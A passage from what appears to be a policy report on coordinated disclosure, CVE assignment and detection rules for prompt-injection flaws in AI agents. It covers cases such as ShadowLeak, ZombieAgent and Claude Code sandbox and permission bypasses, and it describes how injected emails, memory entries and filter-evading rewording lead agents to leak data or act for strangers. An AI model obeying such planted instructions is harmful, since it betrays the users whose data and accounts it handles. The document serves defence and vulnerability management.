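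ShadowLeak belonged in a private report even by Bargury's standard, because the missing restriction on addresses was an architectural error. If Radware had published its email on June 18, anyone could have sent it to ChatGPT users for about seven weeks, and those users could have protected themselves only by disconnecting Gmail or avoiding Deep Research. Bargury could fairly reply that users never got to make that choice. He would also be right that "resolved" was misleading, since OpenAI marked ShadowLeak resolved on September 3 and a modified attack was working by the end of that month.

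Meged's last finding also looks like a conventional vulnerability, with a list of affected versions and a simple cause: the harness approved an entire site instead of particular pages. The sequence as a whole gives Bargury more support. After the second round, customers had good reason to want a warning against putting strangers' text and valuable secrets in the same workflow. RyotaK, who had reported around 50 ways past Claude Code's permission system by June 2026, gives almost the same advice.

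Anthropic or the finders could have issued such a warning without revealing any attack. Both sequences are therefore reasons to tell users about the general exposure early but keep the specific flaw private until the vendor repairs it. Bargury's approach suits the early warning, while conventional disclosure suits the specific flaw. This split works less well when the vendor insists that no repair is possible, because there is then no fix to wait for.

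### Standard embargo lengths

Organisations that report many flaws set a standard period for keeping details private so that they don't have to negotiate one for each flaw. Google's Project Zero looks for serious flaws in widely used software. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys flaws from independent finders and reports them to vendors. The rules of Project Zero, ZDI and CERT/CC would have led to very different publication dates for ZombieAgent, which Radware reported on September 26, 2025.

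| Organisation | Standard period | Main exceptions | Publication date for ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the first report, whether or not a fix exists | Earlier or later in special circumstances, such as active attacks or a repair that requires changing a technical standard | November 10, 36 days before the fix |
| Project Zero | 90 days; if the vendor fixes the flaw in time, 30 days after the fix | 7 days to produce a fix if attackers are already using the flaw | January 15 |
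| ZDI | 120 days | 30, 60 or 90 days if an earlier patch failed, depending on severity and the risk of attack | January 24, or between October 26 and December 25 as a failed patch |

CERT/CC's short period puts pressure on slow vendors, but in this case it would have exposed ChatGPT users for five weeks. Project Zero's rule would have worked well, since the fix came on day 81 and the details would have been published a month later. Radware published them 23 days after the fix, which was close to that schedule.

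ZDI's shorter deadlines for failed patches suit prompt injection particularly well. The vendor already knows the affected part of the product, and anyone who read about the first flaw can find the second more quickly. Yet OpenAI took longer to fix ZombieAgent than ShadowLeak. A finder who bypasses a published fix could reasonably ask for 60 days instead of 90, unless the vendor shows that it needs more time for a larger repair.

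CERT/CC's exception for technical standards may also become more relevant. If several agents share a flaw because they follow the same standard for connecting to tools, the standard's maintainers may have to change it first, and a 45-day deadline is unrealistic for that.

### Hosted services and installed software

Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix mainly so that people can install it. A hosted service such as ChatGPT doesn't need that time, because the vendor can update everyone at once. A shorter wait may still help, because the finder can test the repair and other vendors can check whether the pattern works on their products. A week or two would often be enough, if the vendor says when it has changed the service. In the ShadowLeak case, OpenAI made the change without telling Radware, so Radware couldn't have started such a wait on time.

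Fixing a hosted service doesn't undo earlier damage. Attackers may already have copied someone's email, and users depend on OpenAI to check, because the records that could show it are on OpenAI's servers. If an attacker planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory before December 16, a fix that only prevented new ones would leave the old ones in place. The vendor has to remove or disable the old instructions, or tell users to check what their assistant remembers.

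While customers are still updating installed software, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what changed, so keeping the details private protects slow updaters less each day. Automatic updates help a lot. When the record for Meged's last finding appeared, people who received Claude Code's automatic updates already had the fix, while everyone else needed to update by hand, according to GitLab's copy of the advisory.

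Copied configurations are harder to fix. RyotaK found that an example workflow in Anthropic's documentation let any stranger trigger the agent, and many projects had copied it. Anthropic could correct the example and make its software safer by default, but it couldn't edit the copies in other people's repositories. The owners of those repositories needed to know which line to look for, and telling them also gave attackers that information.

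When customers must change a setting to fix a flaw, the vendor can first release any protection that works without their help, then publish the instructions for changing it, and publish the full attack later. The instructions alone will give skilled attackers a good idea of the flaw, but customers won't know to make the change without them.

### How long documented cases took

The finders' timelines and public records give usable dates for six cases. Four concern Anthropic's coding tools and two concern ChatGPT, so they are better evidence about those two vendors than about the industry.

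| Case | Reported | Fixed | Published | Report to fix | Report to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak, hosted | June 18, 2025 | Early August 2025 | September 18, 2025 | About 7 weeks | 92 days |
| ZombieAgent, hosted | September 26, 2025 | December 16, 2025 | January 8, 2026 | 81 days | 104 days |
| Claude Code Action, permission bypass | January 12, 2026 | January 16, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | 4 days | 140 days |
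| Claude Code Action, unsafe example | January 17, 2026 | Several rounds, February to April 2026 | June 1, 2026 | Up to about 3 months | 135 days |
| Claude Code, network sandbox bypass, installed | Around the start of April 2026 | March 31, 2026, by Anthropic's account | May 2026 | Fixed before the report | Under 2 months |
| Claude Code, Meged's last finding, installed | By June 12, 2026 | By June 23, 2026 | Advisory June 23, full account August 2026 | Unclear | At least 11 days to the advisory |

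The June dates in the last row come from MITRE's public record of the flaw, *Claude Code* (2026). GitHub reserved the identifier on June 12, so Anthropic presumably had Meged's report by then.

Project Zero calculated that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the conventional flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. ShadowLeak took close to 52 days to fix, and ZombieAgent close to 80. The six cases here don't suggest that agent flaws take much longer to fix than other serious flaws, but they are too few to rule it out.

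RyotaK's two reports required different kinds of fixes. The permission bypass worked because Anthropic's software trusted any account labelled as a GitHub application, although anyone can create such an application. Anthropic added a check for a human account and fixed the bypass in four days. The unsafe example had no single cause to remove, so Anthropic made several changes. It stopped publishing the agent's summaries by default, restricted commands, hid secrets from the programs that the agent started, and ignored bug reports that someone had edited after the agent's job began. RyotaK found bypasses along the way and earned a $1,000 bonus for them, on top of a $3,800 bounty.

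RyotaK published both findings together, so the fix that took four days stayed private for another 136 days. This was probably sensible, since describing the bypass would have drawn attention to the related flaw that Anthropic was still repairing. Aonan Guan's "Comment and Control" finding also took about six months to become public. The time to publication can therefore reflect a whole family of flaws more than the speed of one repair.

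Published cases also make vendors look faster than they are. If a vendor ignores a flaw for a year and the terms forbid disclosure, the flaw has no public timeline and can't appear in the table. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) gives an idea of how many such cases there may be. The firm Alt Security reported dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol. Vendors had fixed the five it described publicly, but many of the others were still unfixed in November 2026.

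### Publishing part of a finding

Alt Security used one form of partial publication. It disclosed roughly how many flaws it had found and what kind of software was affected, but identified only the flaws that had fixes. This warns companies that use such software without pointing attackers to an unrepaired product. But it doesn't help a company with twenty connectors decide which ones to switch off.

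In July 2025, Project Zero began trying another form of disclosure. About a week after it reports a flaw, it names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Customers learn that a fix should be coming, and the vendor knows that people are watching. This is riskier for agents, because the product's name alone can narrow an attacker's search. A calendar assistant, for example, reads only a few kinds of outside text, and invitations are an obvious place to start.

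After a fix, the finder still has to decide how much detail to publish. Radware published the full text of a ShadowLeak email and noted that many variations would have worked. The email no longer worked on Deep Research, but Radware listed other connected services that could carry the same pattern, including calendars and shared documents. With a few changes, the published text might well have worked on somebody else's agent. Radware could have explained every step of the attack and the reason for the fix without publishing the full email.

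Researchers have a legitimate reason to keep the exact text available, since nobody can check a claimed 100% success rate from a description alone. A restricted evidence archive can meet this need. The finder deposits the payloads, the complete logs and the model versions with a university or another trusted body, and publishes a description. Other researchers and affected vendors apply for access, and a named person decides who gets it.

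Such an archive needs a rule for when to open or delete its contents. Payloads for a retired model may be harmless after a year, or may still work on products that copied its design. Strict access also tends to favour large companies and well-known universities, so an independent developer could be refused the evidence needed to repair a vulnerable agent. A harmless test that shows whether the agent is vulnerable would be more useful to that developer than the original payload.

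A finder worried about losing credit during a long embargo can publish a hash of the complete report on the day they send it. The hash reveals nothing practical about the contents, but once the report is public, anyone can hash it and confirm that the finder had it on the earlier date. The hash would also help in disputes over duplicates, provided the vendor kept similar records of its own discoveries.

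### When to end an embargo early

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. If a second person finds it independently, others may have found it too and may not report it.

Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox, which was supposed to let the agent contact only approved sites. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate. The company had already found the flaw itself, according to Xakep's *Anthropic исправила проблему обхода песочницы в Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic added the fix to the sandbox's public code on March 27 and included it in Claude Code version 2.1.88 on March 31, though Guan dates the fix to version 2.1.90. Users received no specific warning, even though the flaw had existed for more than five months and anyone could read the fix.

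By then there was little reason to keep the flaw private. At least two parties had found it, a fix existed, and attackers could see from the code where to look. Customers who had relied on the sandbox could have used the information to check for leaked secrets and replace them.

The chance of rediscovery depends on how many people are looking. If other finders find a flaw at an average rate of λ per day, the chance that at least one finds it within t days is 1 − e^(−λt). The rates below are hypothetical.

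| Average rate of rediscovery | Within 45 days | Within 90 days | Within 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 12% | 22% | 28% |
| Once a month | 78% | 95% | 98% |

The formula assumes that finders work independently and at a steady rate, which is optimistic. A conference talk or a popular article can send dozens of people to the same product in a week. In early 2026, RyotaK was working through several rounds of fixes to one of Claude Code's GitHub tools when Tenable (2026) reported another flaw in the same tool on February 12, involving a settings file that an attacker could supply. The two flaws were different, but researchers who search the same small area will sometimes find the same one. The finder of a flaw in a popular agent probably shouldn't count on 90 days of secrecy.

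Active exploitation is a stronger reason to end an embargo, because at least some attackers already know the attack. On February 17, a month after RyotaK reported Anthropic's unsafe example, attackers exploited a similar configuration in the repository of Cline, another coding agent. RyotaK published the full account 104 days later.

The right response in February was a prominent warning to remove the setting, with no explanation of how to exploit it. Publishing everything then would have helped other attackers while Anthropic's repairs were still failing, but saying nothing until June would have been worse for anyone with the same setting in their repository. Anthropic's documentation already described the setting as risky, but a warning in documentation is much easier to ignore than news of an attack.

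Finders rarely have the evidence to tell whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The vendor of a hosted agent can search its logs, but a search for the finder's exact text would miss other versions of the attack. The vendor should look for the attack's effects, such as an assistant opening dozens of similar addresses after reading one email. With an installed agent, much of the evidence is on customers' machines, so a vendor that has seen no attacks may have no way to see them.

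### Reporting deadlines under EU law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets legal reporting deadlines for some of these cases. From September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that becomes aware that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe security incidents that affect a product have similar early deadlines, and a final report is due about a month later.

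The Act covers "products with digital elements", which include software sold on its own. The Act should therefore cover an agent that a company supplies commercially in the EU and that customers install, such as a coding assistant. The reporting duty also applies to products that were on sale before the Act took effect. Prompt injection is not exempt, because the Act defines a vulnerability broadly as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit.

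The Act's coverage of hosted agents is less clear. It includes remote processing when the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If the calendar assistant comes as a phone app that sends every request to its maker's servers, those servers are probably covered. If people use the same assistant only through a website, it is probably outside the Act, although other EU rules on cybersecurity may apply. The Act also excludes open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business, such as the weekend author's agent.

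The Act's 24-hour deadline applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, so a finder's demonstration does not trigger it. Radware's reports alone would not have met this condition. The attack on Cline might have met it if the duty had applied in February, but lawyers could have argued over whether the vulnerability was in Anthropic's product or in the way Cline had configured it.

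Reporting a flaw to the authorities doesn't make it public either. The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other affected countries, but it can delay this on security grounds, for instance while coordinated disclosure is under way. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. For the cake invitation, the notice could tell users to turn off calendar editing without quoting the invitation.

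## Whether a finding gets a CVE ID and a public advisory

A company with thousands of programs on its machines can't read every vendor's notices, so it relies on a vulnerability scanner, which lists the installed software and compares each product and version with public CVE records. When the scanner finds a match, someone gets a ticket to install the update. Repair deadlines can depend on the same records. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, refers to CVSS severity scores.

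Without a CVE ID, vulnerability scanners have nothing to match, so they don't flag machines running a vulnerable agent. People who haven't updated get no warning. Defenders also lack a common name for the problem. *No CVE No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, gives the example of a data-poisoning method that every researcher describes differently, which makes it harder to write detections or agree on repair deadlines.

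A CVE ID helps less when the vulnerable part has no version number. Customers of a hosted assistant have nothing to scan, and a scanner that checks versions won't detect a risky workflow file copied from Anthropic's documentation. A public record still gives customers an ID to search for and to quote when they ask the vendor what happened.

### The CVE rules as a series of questions

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules for CNAs took effect on August 25, 2026. The rules use "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. Most of the rules that matter for prompt injection use "should", so a CNA can refuse an ID for a real flaw without breaking a requirement.

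The rules are not in the order in which a finder would need them. Rearranged as questions, the relevant ones look like this:

| Question | Rule | If yes | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the product ever been publicly available? | 4.2.10 | Continue. If not, the CNA should not assign an ID | Little |
| Can an attacker use the flaw to cause harm or break a security policy? | 4.1, 4.1.2 | It can count as a vulnerability | A lot, because the policy can be implicit |
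| Does the attack only get past imperfect detection? | 4.1.6 | The CNA should not call it a vulnerability, with some exceptions | A lot, because the rule has no measure of how bad a filter must be |
| Does it depend on a well-documented setting that an authorised user changed? | 4.1.3.5 | The CNA should not call it a vulnerability | Some, over what counts as well documented |
| Could it do significant harm, or does anyone besides the vendor need to act or assess their risk? | 4.2.2.2 | The CNA should disclose it and assign an ID | A lot, over "significant" |
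| Is the CNA refusing solely because the product uses AI? | 4.2.3 | It must not | Little, but other reasons are easy to find |
| Do several products have the same flaw? | 4.2.13, 4.2.14 | One ID for shared code, usually separate IDs otherwise | Some, because vendors may not know what they share |
| Is the CNA still unsure after a good-faith effort? | 4.4.3 | It should assign an ID | Only the CNA knows whether it is unsure |

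The definition of a vulnerability covers product weaknesses that can damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" helps finders of agent flaws because the policy doesn't have to be written down. The calendar company probably never wrote a rule against strangers renaming its customers' meetings, but any customer would expect that rule to apply.

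A vendor can still argue that its policy never covered the attack. GitHub does roughly this by leaving users responsible for content they choose to give an AI tool. Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should agree if a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, but the determination rules don't tell them to accept a supplier's denial.

A low-severity finding can still get a CVE ID. Under rule 4.2.2.1, a CNA should assign an ID to any vulnerability within its scope if it has reasonable evidence and the flaw is already public or likely to become so. In its pilot for AI companies that find flaws, the CVE Program wants an ID for every qualifying public disclosure "regardless of severity level". The cake invitation could therefore qualify even though it is only a prank. Giving the vendor a publication date would help the finder show that the flaw is likely to become public.

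Under the same pilot, participants should not assign an ID if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an unsupported installation or one with no real-world relevance. This limit may affect agent findings, so a finder who built an unusual laboratory set-up to make an attack work should explain why customers would run something similar.

A vendor also can't reasonably refuse an ID just because no fix exists, since Rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning IDs to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix is available. The vendor may be right that it can't fix prompt injection, but that doesn't determine whether its product lets an outsider steal a password.

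Rule 4.2.3 is one of the few firm requirements here. A CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as artificial intelligence or cloud services. It can still conclude that an AI product behaved as designed, so a vendor that is reluctant to assign an ID will seldom need to cite the type of technology. Rule 4.4.3 has a similar weakness. Under that rule, a CNA that is in doubt should assign an ID, but this has no effect on a vendor that is mistakenly sure an ID isn't warranted.

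### A payload that gets past a filter

Suppose the calendar company adds a filter for suspicious invitations, and a finder gets the cake request past it by writing in Portuguese. The filter could never catch everything, so under rule 4.1.6 the bypass normally shouldn't get a CVE ID.

The rule allows an ID if the filter is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific vulnerability of its own. A filter that stops reading after 500 characters would have a specific vulnerability, an ordinary coding error that an engineer could find and fix. "Fundamentally ineffective" is harder to apply. David C points out that attackers can reword a payload endlessly, so every filter that blocks particular phrases is arguably fundamentally ineffective, and the CVE Program seems unlikely to want an ID for each of them. A sensible CNA would consider what the vendor promised. The case for an ID would be stronger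 if the vendor told customers that the filter makes outside invitations safe than if it advertised the filter as a way to reduce spam.

The exception for imperfect detection covers only the filter. If an injection gets past the filter and the assistant edits the calendar without asking, the missing confirmation step may be a separate vulnerability. Titling the report "filter bypass" makes that easier for the vendor to overlook.

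### A harness error that leaks credentials

The decision is much easier when a harness approves a harmless-looking command and then posts the output, including an access key, in a public comment. The error is in a product, an outsider can exploit it, and it exposes a customer's secret. Customers also need to replace their keys, so the flaw meets both conditions in rule 4.2.2.2. The vendor should publish the flaw and assign a CVE ID.

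In August 2026, Amazon itself assigned a CVE ID to a comparable harness error in Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for building agents. The record cites CWE-1427. One tool was supposed to ask a person for consent before it ran code. An attacker could use a crafted prompt to turn off that request, by passing a setting through a second tool, and then run code on the agent's machine. Amazon scored the flaw 9.2 on CVSS 4.0 and told users to update to version 0.8.5.

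The case for a CVE ID is less clear when the leak depends on how a customer configured the agent. CNAs should treat surprising or poorly documented insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but not a well-documented configuration change by an authorised user. Vendors therefore have a reasonable argument against assigning a CVE ID to Guan's "Comment and Control" attack, because some of the exposed customers had overridden GitHub's default protection for secrets.

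The argument doesn't cover everything Guan found. His attack on Copilot got past three protections that GitHub had built against such attacks, and the repository's owner had no fair chance to notice the hidden text. A warning that a vendor adds after receiving a report also shouldn't count for much. Rule 4.1.3.4 allows CNAs to excuse defaults that are "consistently well-documented and widely-known". Customers who installed the product before the warning could reasonably dispute that its default met that description.

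### One pattern in three agents

If three agents have the same vulnerable code, they must share one ID under rule 4.2.13. Each should get its own ID if they share no code or if the CNA isn't sure whether they do. "Comment and Control" would therefore lead to three IDs, possibly from three different CNAs. But if a CNA can't tell whether two problems within one product need separate repairs, it should assign a single ID.

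Rule 4.2.14 governs how many CVE IDs to assign when vulnerable products depend on another product's features or on a common technical standard. If the feature or standard can be used securely, the CNA must assign each vulnerable product its own ID. If it can't, the CNA must assign a single ID to cover them all. If the CNA doesn't know, it should assign separate IDs.

Suppose three calendar assistants call the same language model, and each lets a stranger rename meetings through prompt injection. These are better treated as three separate flaws, each with its own ID, because each vendor can repair its own assistant. Even if the model can always be tricked, a harness with a confirmation step can use it without letting a stranger rename meetings. A single ID would make more sense for a connector standard that required agents to obey text from any server, since there would be no secure way to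 follow it.

The pattern itself gets no ID, because every CVE record must identify at least one product. A customer with all three agents may see three records and not realise that one attack works on all of them. Rule 4.1.14 encourages CNAs to explain how IDs are related when this would help, for example in a record's description. But the vendor that publishes first may not know about the other two, or may be under an embargo that prevents it from mentioning them. A coordinator could solve this by giving all three vendors the same sentence to add to their records once the last embargo ends.

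If a patch fixes only part of a flaw, the CNA may assign a new ID or keep the old one. A new ID is usually better for customers, because if the CNA keeps the old ID and forgets to update the list of affected versions, scanners will mark every system with the first patch as safe.

### When the vendor refuses

What happens after the first CNA, often the vendor itself, refuses to assign an ID depends on whether the flaw is already public.

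If a flaw is public and the CNA refuses to assign an ID or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the case goes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. The Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, it must have another CNA assign the ID within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. This is often a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that no other CNA will take.

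No such timetable applies to a private flaw. If the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute. If the vendor accepts the flaw but won't assign an ID, a finder who is also a CNA with a suitable scope can assign one, or ask a CNA of last resort to do so. Finders therefore have more leverage after they publish, which gives them a reason to publish early even though the system is meant to encourage patience.

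The CVE Board (2026) discussed one such dispute in January. A vendor's CNA didn't consider a reported issue to be a vulnerability, so a second CNA took the matter to MITRE on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. The minutes don't name the companies or mention AI, but prompt injection tends to cause this kind of disagreement. Board members explained that the widely quoted 72 hours for assigning an ID start only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, so a vendor still assessing a private report hasn't missed the deadline.

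A confidential bounty programme's terms may restrict the assignment or publication of CVE records, but rule 3.2.4.2 requires a CNA to offer a way to request an ID without such terms. A CNA that doesn't offer one loses its right to decide first. The rule doesn't release finders from terms they have already accepted, so a finder who cares more about a public record than a bounty is better off looking for the vendor's CVE contact before filling in the bounty form.

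Many vendors of small agents are not CNAs, so other organisations assign CVE IDs for their products. The security company VulnCheck did so for Context7, which supplies documentation to coding agents, and for MoviePilot, an open-source program with an AI agent. The Cloud Security Alliance recently became a CNA and has a foundation working on how to coordinate agent flaws, but it can initially assign IDs only for its own software tools, according to SecurityBrief UK.

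A CVE ID from a third party can arrive late. The Context7 flaw let attackers plant instructions that reached other people's coding agents when they requested routine documentation. Its CVE record says the flaw became public on March 5, 2026, but VulnCheck didn't publish the record until August 18, 166 days later. During that time, attackers could read about the flaw, but a scanner that relied on CVE records couldn't find it. For MoviePilot, the gap was only three days.

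The cause of the Context7 delay isn't public, but such delays may become more common. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum on AI, participants reported backlogs in publishing IDs and large increases in requests for them. Daniel Larson of CISA said CNAs of last resort were having to make decisions with incomplete technical information and were having trouble working out who is responsible for abandoned projects.

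### Findings with and without identifiers

| Finding | CVE ID | How customers use the product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2025-32711 | Hosted | Rated it Critical |
| Flaw in Google's Gemini CLI | CVE-2026-12537 | Installed | Accepted it as a product flaw |
| Meged's last finding, Claude Code | CVE-2026-54316 | Installed | Fixed it and published an advisory |
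| "Comment and Control", Anthropic's review tool | None by April 15, 2026 | In customers' GitHub workflows | Blocked a command and warned customers |
| "Comment and Control", Google's Gemini CLI Action | None by April 15, 2026 | In customers' GitHub workflows | Changed the system prompt |
| "Comment and Control", GitHub's Copilot agent | None by April 15, 2026 | Hosted by GitHub | Called it a known consequence of the design |

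Neither hosting nor severity explains the difference. EchoLeak has a public record even though Microsoft could repair Copilot for everyone at once. Anthropic scored Guan's finding 9.4, while Meged's last finding, which has an ID, is only Medium.

The cause of a flaw better explains whether it gets a CVE ID and a public advisory. Meged's last finding came from a specific mistake, the harness's approval of an entire site, whereas GitHub described the Copilot exposure as a limitation of the architecture. A vendor that sees only a general weakness of language models has no obvious version to mark as fixed. Microsoft rejected Tenable's report of an injection through a file's name for a different reason, saying that Workspace Trust should already stop it.

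GitHub's reason is weak under the CVE rules. An ID doesn't require a fix, and GitHub had built protections against the theft Guan demonstrated. Anthropic's position is also hard to defend, at least for customers who used the tool in its default configuration. Anthropic had rated the report Critical, paid for it and changed its code, which looks very much like acknowledging a vulnerability in its own product. Its customers still needed to decide whether to keep using the tool on strangers' pull requests. Google had even less for customers to install, since it responded with new wording in the system prompt, but its customers also had secrets to check.

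Vendors and other CNAs have assigned CVE IDs for prompt injection in agents, including 16 for Wu's reports on email agents, but a finder can't count on getting one.

### Advisories and silent fixes

A CVE record can be very short, so customers usually need the vendor's advisory to know what to do. A vendor that is a CNA must have a public place for this information that doesn't require a login. It should publish an advisory for each CVE ID it assigns, and must publish the CVE record within 72 hours of making the ID public.

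These duties begin only once a flaw has an ID, so a vendor that fixes a flaw without assigning one avoids them. CNAs are not allowed to assign IDs to flaws they intend to keep secret, unless they expect someone else to disclose them. Rule 4.2.2.2 discourages silent fixes when customers need to act, but it is another recommendation (a "should").

Anthropic fixed Claude Code's network sandbox silently, without a specific warning to users. GitLab, by contrast, issued a public warning in October 2026 after one of its employees found that a logged-in user could plant text in an AI agent's instructions and cause commands to run under someone else's name. It assigned CVE-2026-96893, listed the affected versions and told customers which versions to install instead.

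GitLab's record also shows that a public notice can reveal little to an attacker. It gives the kind of injection and its consequences, but it contains no payload and describes the circumstances needed for the attack only as "certain conditions". VulDB, the company that assigned the DeepSeek-Reasonix ID, published a much more detailed record that names the faulty function and links to both the fix and an exploit. A CNA has to include enough detail to distinguish the flaw from similar ones, but this rarely requires the text of an attack.

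Vendors of hosted agents have a better excuse for saying nothing, since customers don't have to install an update. But rule 4.2.2.2 also covers customers who need to assess their risk. Someone who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT before OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak might want to know which dates were affected, whether OpenAI had searched its logs, and what it had looked for. OpenAI could have answered these questions after the fix without explaining how to build a URL that carries stolen data.

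### How many CVE records concern prompt injection

One way to count prompt-injection findings is by CWE-1427, the catalogue entry for the underlying weakness. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and the catalogue's editors place it under command injection, an older error in which outside text becomes a command. According to the entry, developers can introduce the weakness when they design an application, write its code, train its model or connect the model to the application.

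The public database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 CVE records citing CWE-1427 in mid-November 2026. The GCVE database listed 19 in mid-October. At least two of the additional ten were new November records, but the databases may also differ in coverage, so the two counts don't reliably show how much the total grew.

Both totals are surely too low, because CNAs can file indirect injections under other CWEs. For DeepSeek-Reasonix, VulDB cited both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers products that accept untrusted data along with trusted data. A record that cites only CWE-349 isn't counted. If Wu's 16 IDs were all among the 29, they would make up more than half, but nobody outside the team can check because it withheld the ID numbers.

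The 29 records also include findings that some vendors wouldn't consider security flaws. One November record covers REMS, a monitoring product whose logged-in users could get its chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes leaks of that kind.

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) avoided the problem of inconsistent labels by reclassifying about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Several AI agents sorted the records into three groups, with one agent proposing an answer and another criticising it. The agents then matched the attacks on AI itself to a list of attack types from NIST, the US standards agency.

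| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in AI software and its components | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Attacks on the AI itself, including prompt injection | 0.52% | 670 |
| Unrelated to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

Records of attacks on the AI itself began to appear in noticeable numbers in 2024, and Maugeri found that some of NIST's attack types had very little coverage. The 670 records include other attacks besides prompt injection, such as poisoning training data.

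Even a low error rate can distort shares this small. If the agents misclassified just 0.5% of the ordinary records as attacks on AI, they would add about 630 false entries to that group, nearly as many as it contains now. Short CVE descriptions make such mistakes more likely, and Maugeri recommends adding full advisories and using stronger models. The finding that ordinary software errors outnumber attacks on AI is plausible, but the exact ratio is less certain.

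### The CVE AI Working Group's playbook

CNAs could apply the rules more consistently if they had worked examples. The CVE Program set up an AI Working Group in August 2024 to provide guidance, but a survey of the group's members about which cases deserved an ID produced "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, January 2025).

By October 1, 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the draft covers prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files, and is meant to clarify when such problems should get a CVE ID. The group thought most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models. Board members wanted a more precise distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and hadn't decided whether to publish the result as a white paper or a blog post.

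It is unclear whether the CVE Program has published a final version of the playbook. The August 2026 rules list six other documents that CNAs may need, but not the playbook, and the July 2026 forum notes don't mention it either. The October minutes give only the playbook's subject and general approach, so a finder can't yet cite it to a vendor as settled policy on injection.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a firmer position than the working group. It argues that adversarial prompts don't fit the CVE definition, even though they look like vulnerabilities in a model. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model sabotaged through its training data, such as an image classifier that mislabels any picture with a hidden trigger.

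This position suits most agent flaws reasonably well, because an agent is an application and its vendor can add a confirmation step or remove a permission. It works less well when the harness worked as designed and the model followed instructions from an untrusted source. The harness's vendor can then blame the model, and the model's developer can reply that models don't get CVE IDs. Board members broadly supported adding case studies to the CVE website, and a case of this kind would be a good first one.

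## How detection rules for attacks on agents work

Security software uses detection rules to recognise attacks and flag or block them. One rule can sometimes cover three agents with the same weakness, whether their vendors publish three CVE records or none. A customer can install a rule before a fix exists, or after the vendor has declined to make one. The flaw remains, though. Under the CVE Program's rule 4.1.6, someone who rewords an attack to get past a detection rule usually can't get a CVE ID for the bypass.

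### Where a rule can look

| View | In the cake attack | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | The stranger's invitation | The attacker's text, before the model reads it | Whether the agent would obey |
| Assembled prompt | Everything the harness sends to the model | The invitation next to the user's question | Who wrote which part, unless the harness keeps track |
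| Tool-call arguments | The request to rename Friday's meeting | The action, however the attacker worded the invitation | Whether the user wanted it |
| Installed skill files | An add-on that tells the assistant how to manage calendars | Instructions and code, before anyone runs them | Anything the skill downloads later |
| Later behaviour | A renamed meeting after a question about the schedule | The whole sequence of events | The chance to prevent the harm |

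How well a rule for incoming content works also depends on the format it reads. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave detectors the same web pages as HTML, as Markdown (a simpler text format) and as an accessibility tree, the outline that screen readers use. Every version contained the full injection, but the share of attacks caught in the Markdown version fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for some subtler attacks, such as those that changed the agent's role, and by about 4 points for blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best single format, and 88% when an alert in any of the three formats counted. Checking all three can also cause more false alarms, since an alert in any one format is enough to flag a harmless page.

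Some products check an agent's activity at several points. The documentation for ADK, Google's kit for building agents, describes a plugin that inspects the user's message, the assembled prompt and the arguments of each tool call.

Rules for tool calls work best when the call is dangerous in itself. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system with 170 default rules for actions such as deleting a disk's contents or running a script immediately after downloading it. Another 2026 paper with the same main title, *AgentTrust*, separates threats with a fixed signature from those that depend on what an action means. Renaming a meeting belongs to the second kind, because the call looks the same whether the calendar's owner or a stranger wanted it.

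Defenders can check skill files with existing general-purpose rules for finding backdoors and malware. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) started with 115,209 of these rules and kept 58,674 after removing duplicates and unusable ones. Because the rules weren't designed for agent skills, the researchers used them as a quick first check before running the skill and having a model analyse it.

Monitoring an agent's behaviour can reveal an attack whose individual steps look harmless. Uber has published software that collects activity records from Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and other agents and passes them to a detector. A behavioural rule could flag a case where the user only asked a question but the assistant edited the calendar. Such rules need good records, though, and Meged's last attack on Claude Code left no logs.

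### NOVA, and one rule at three levels

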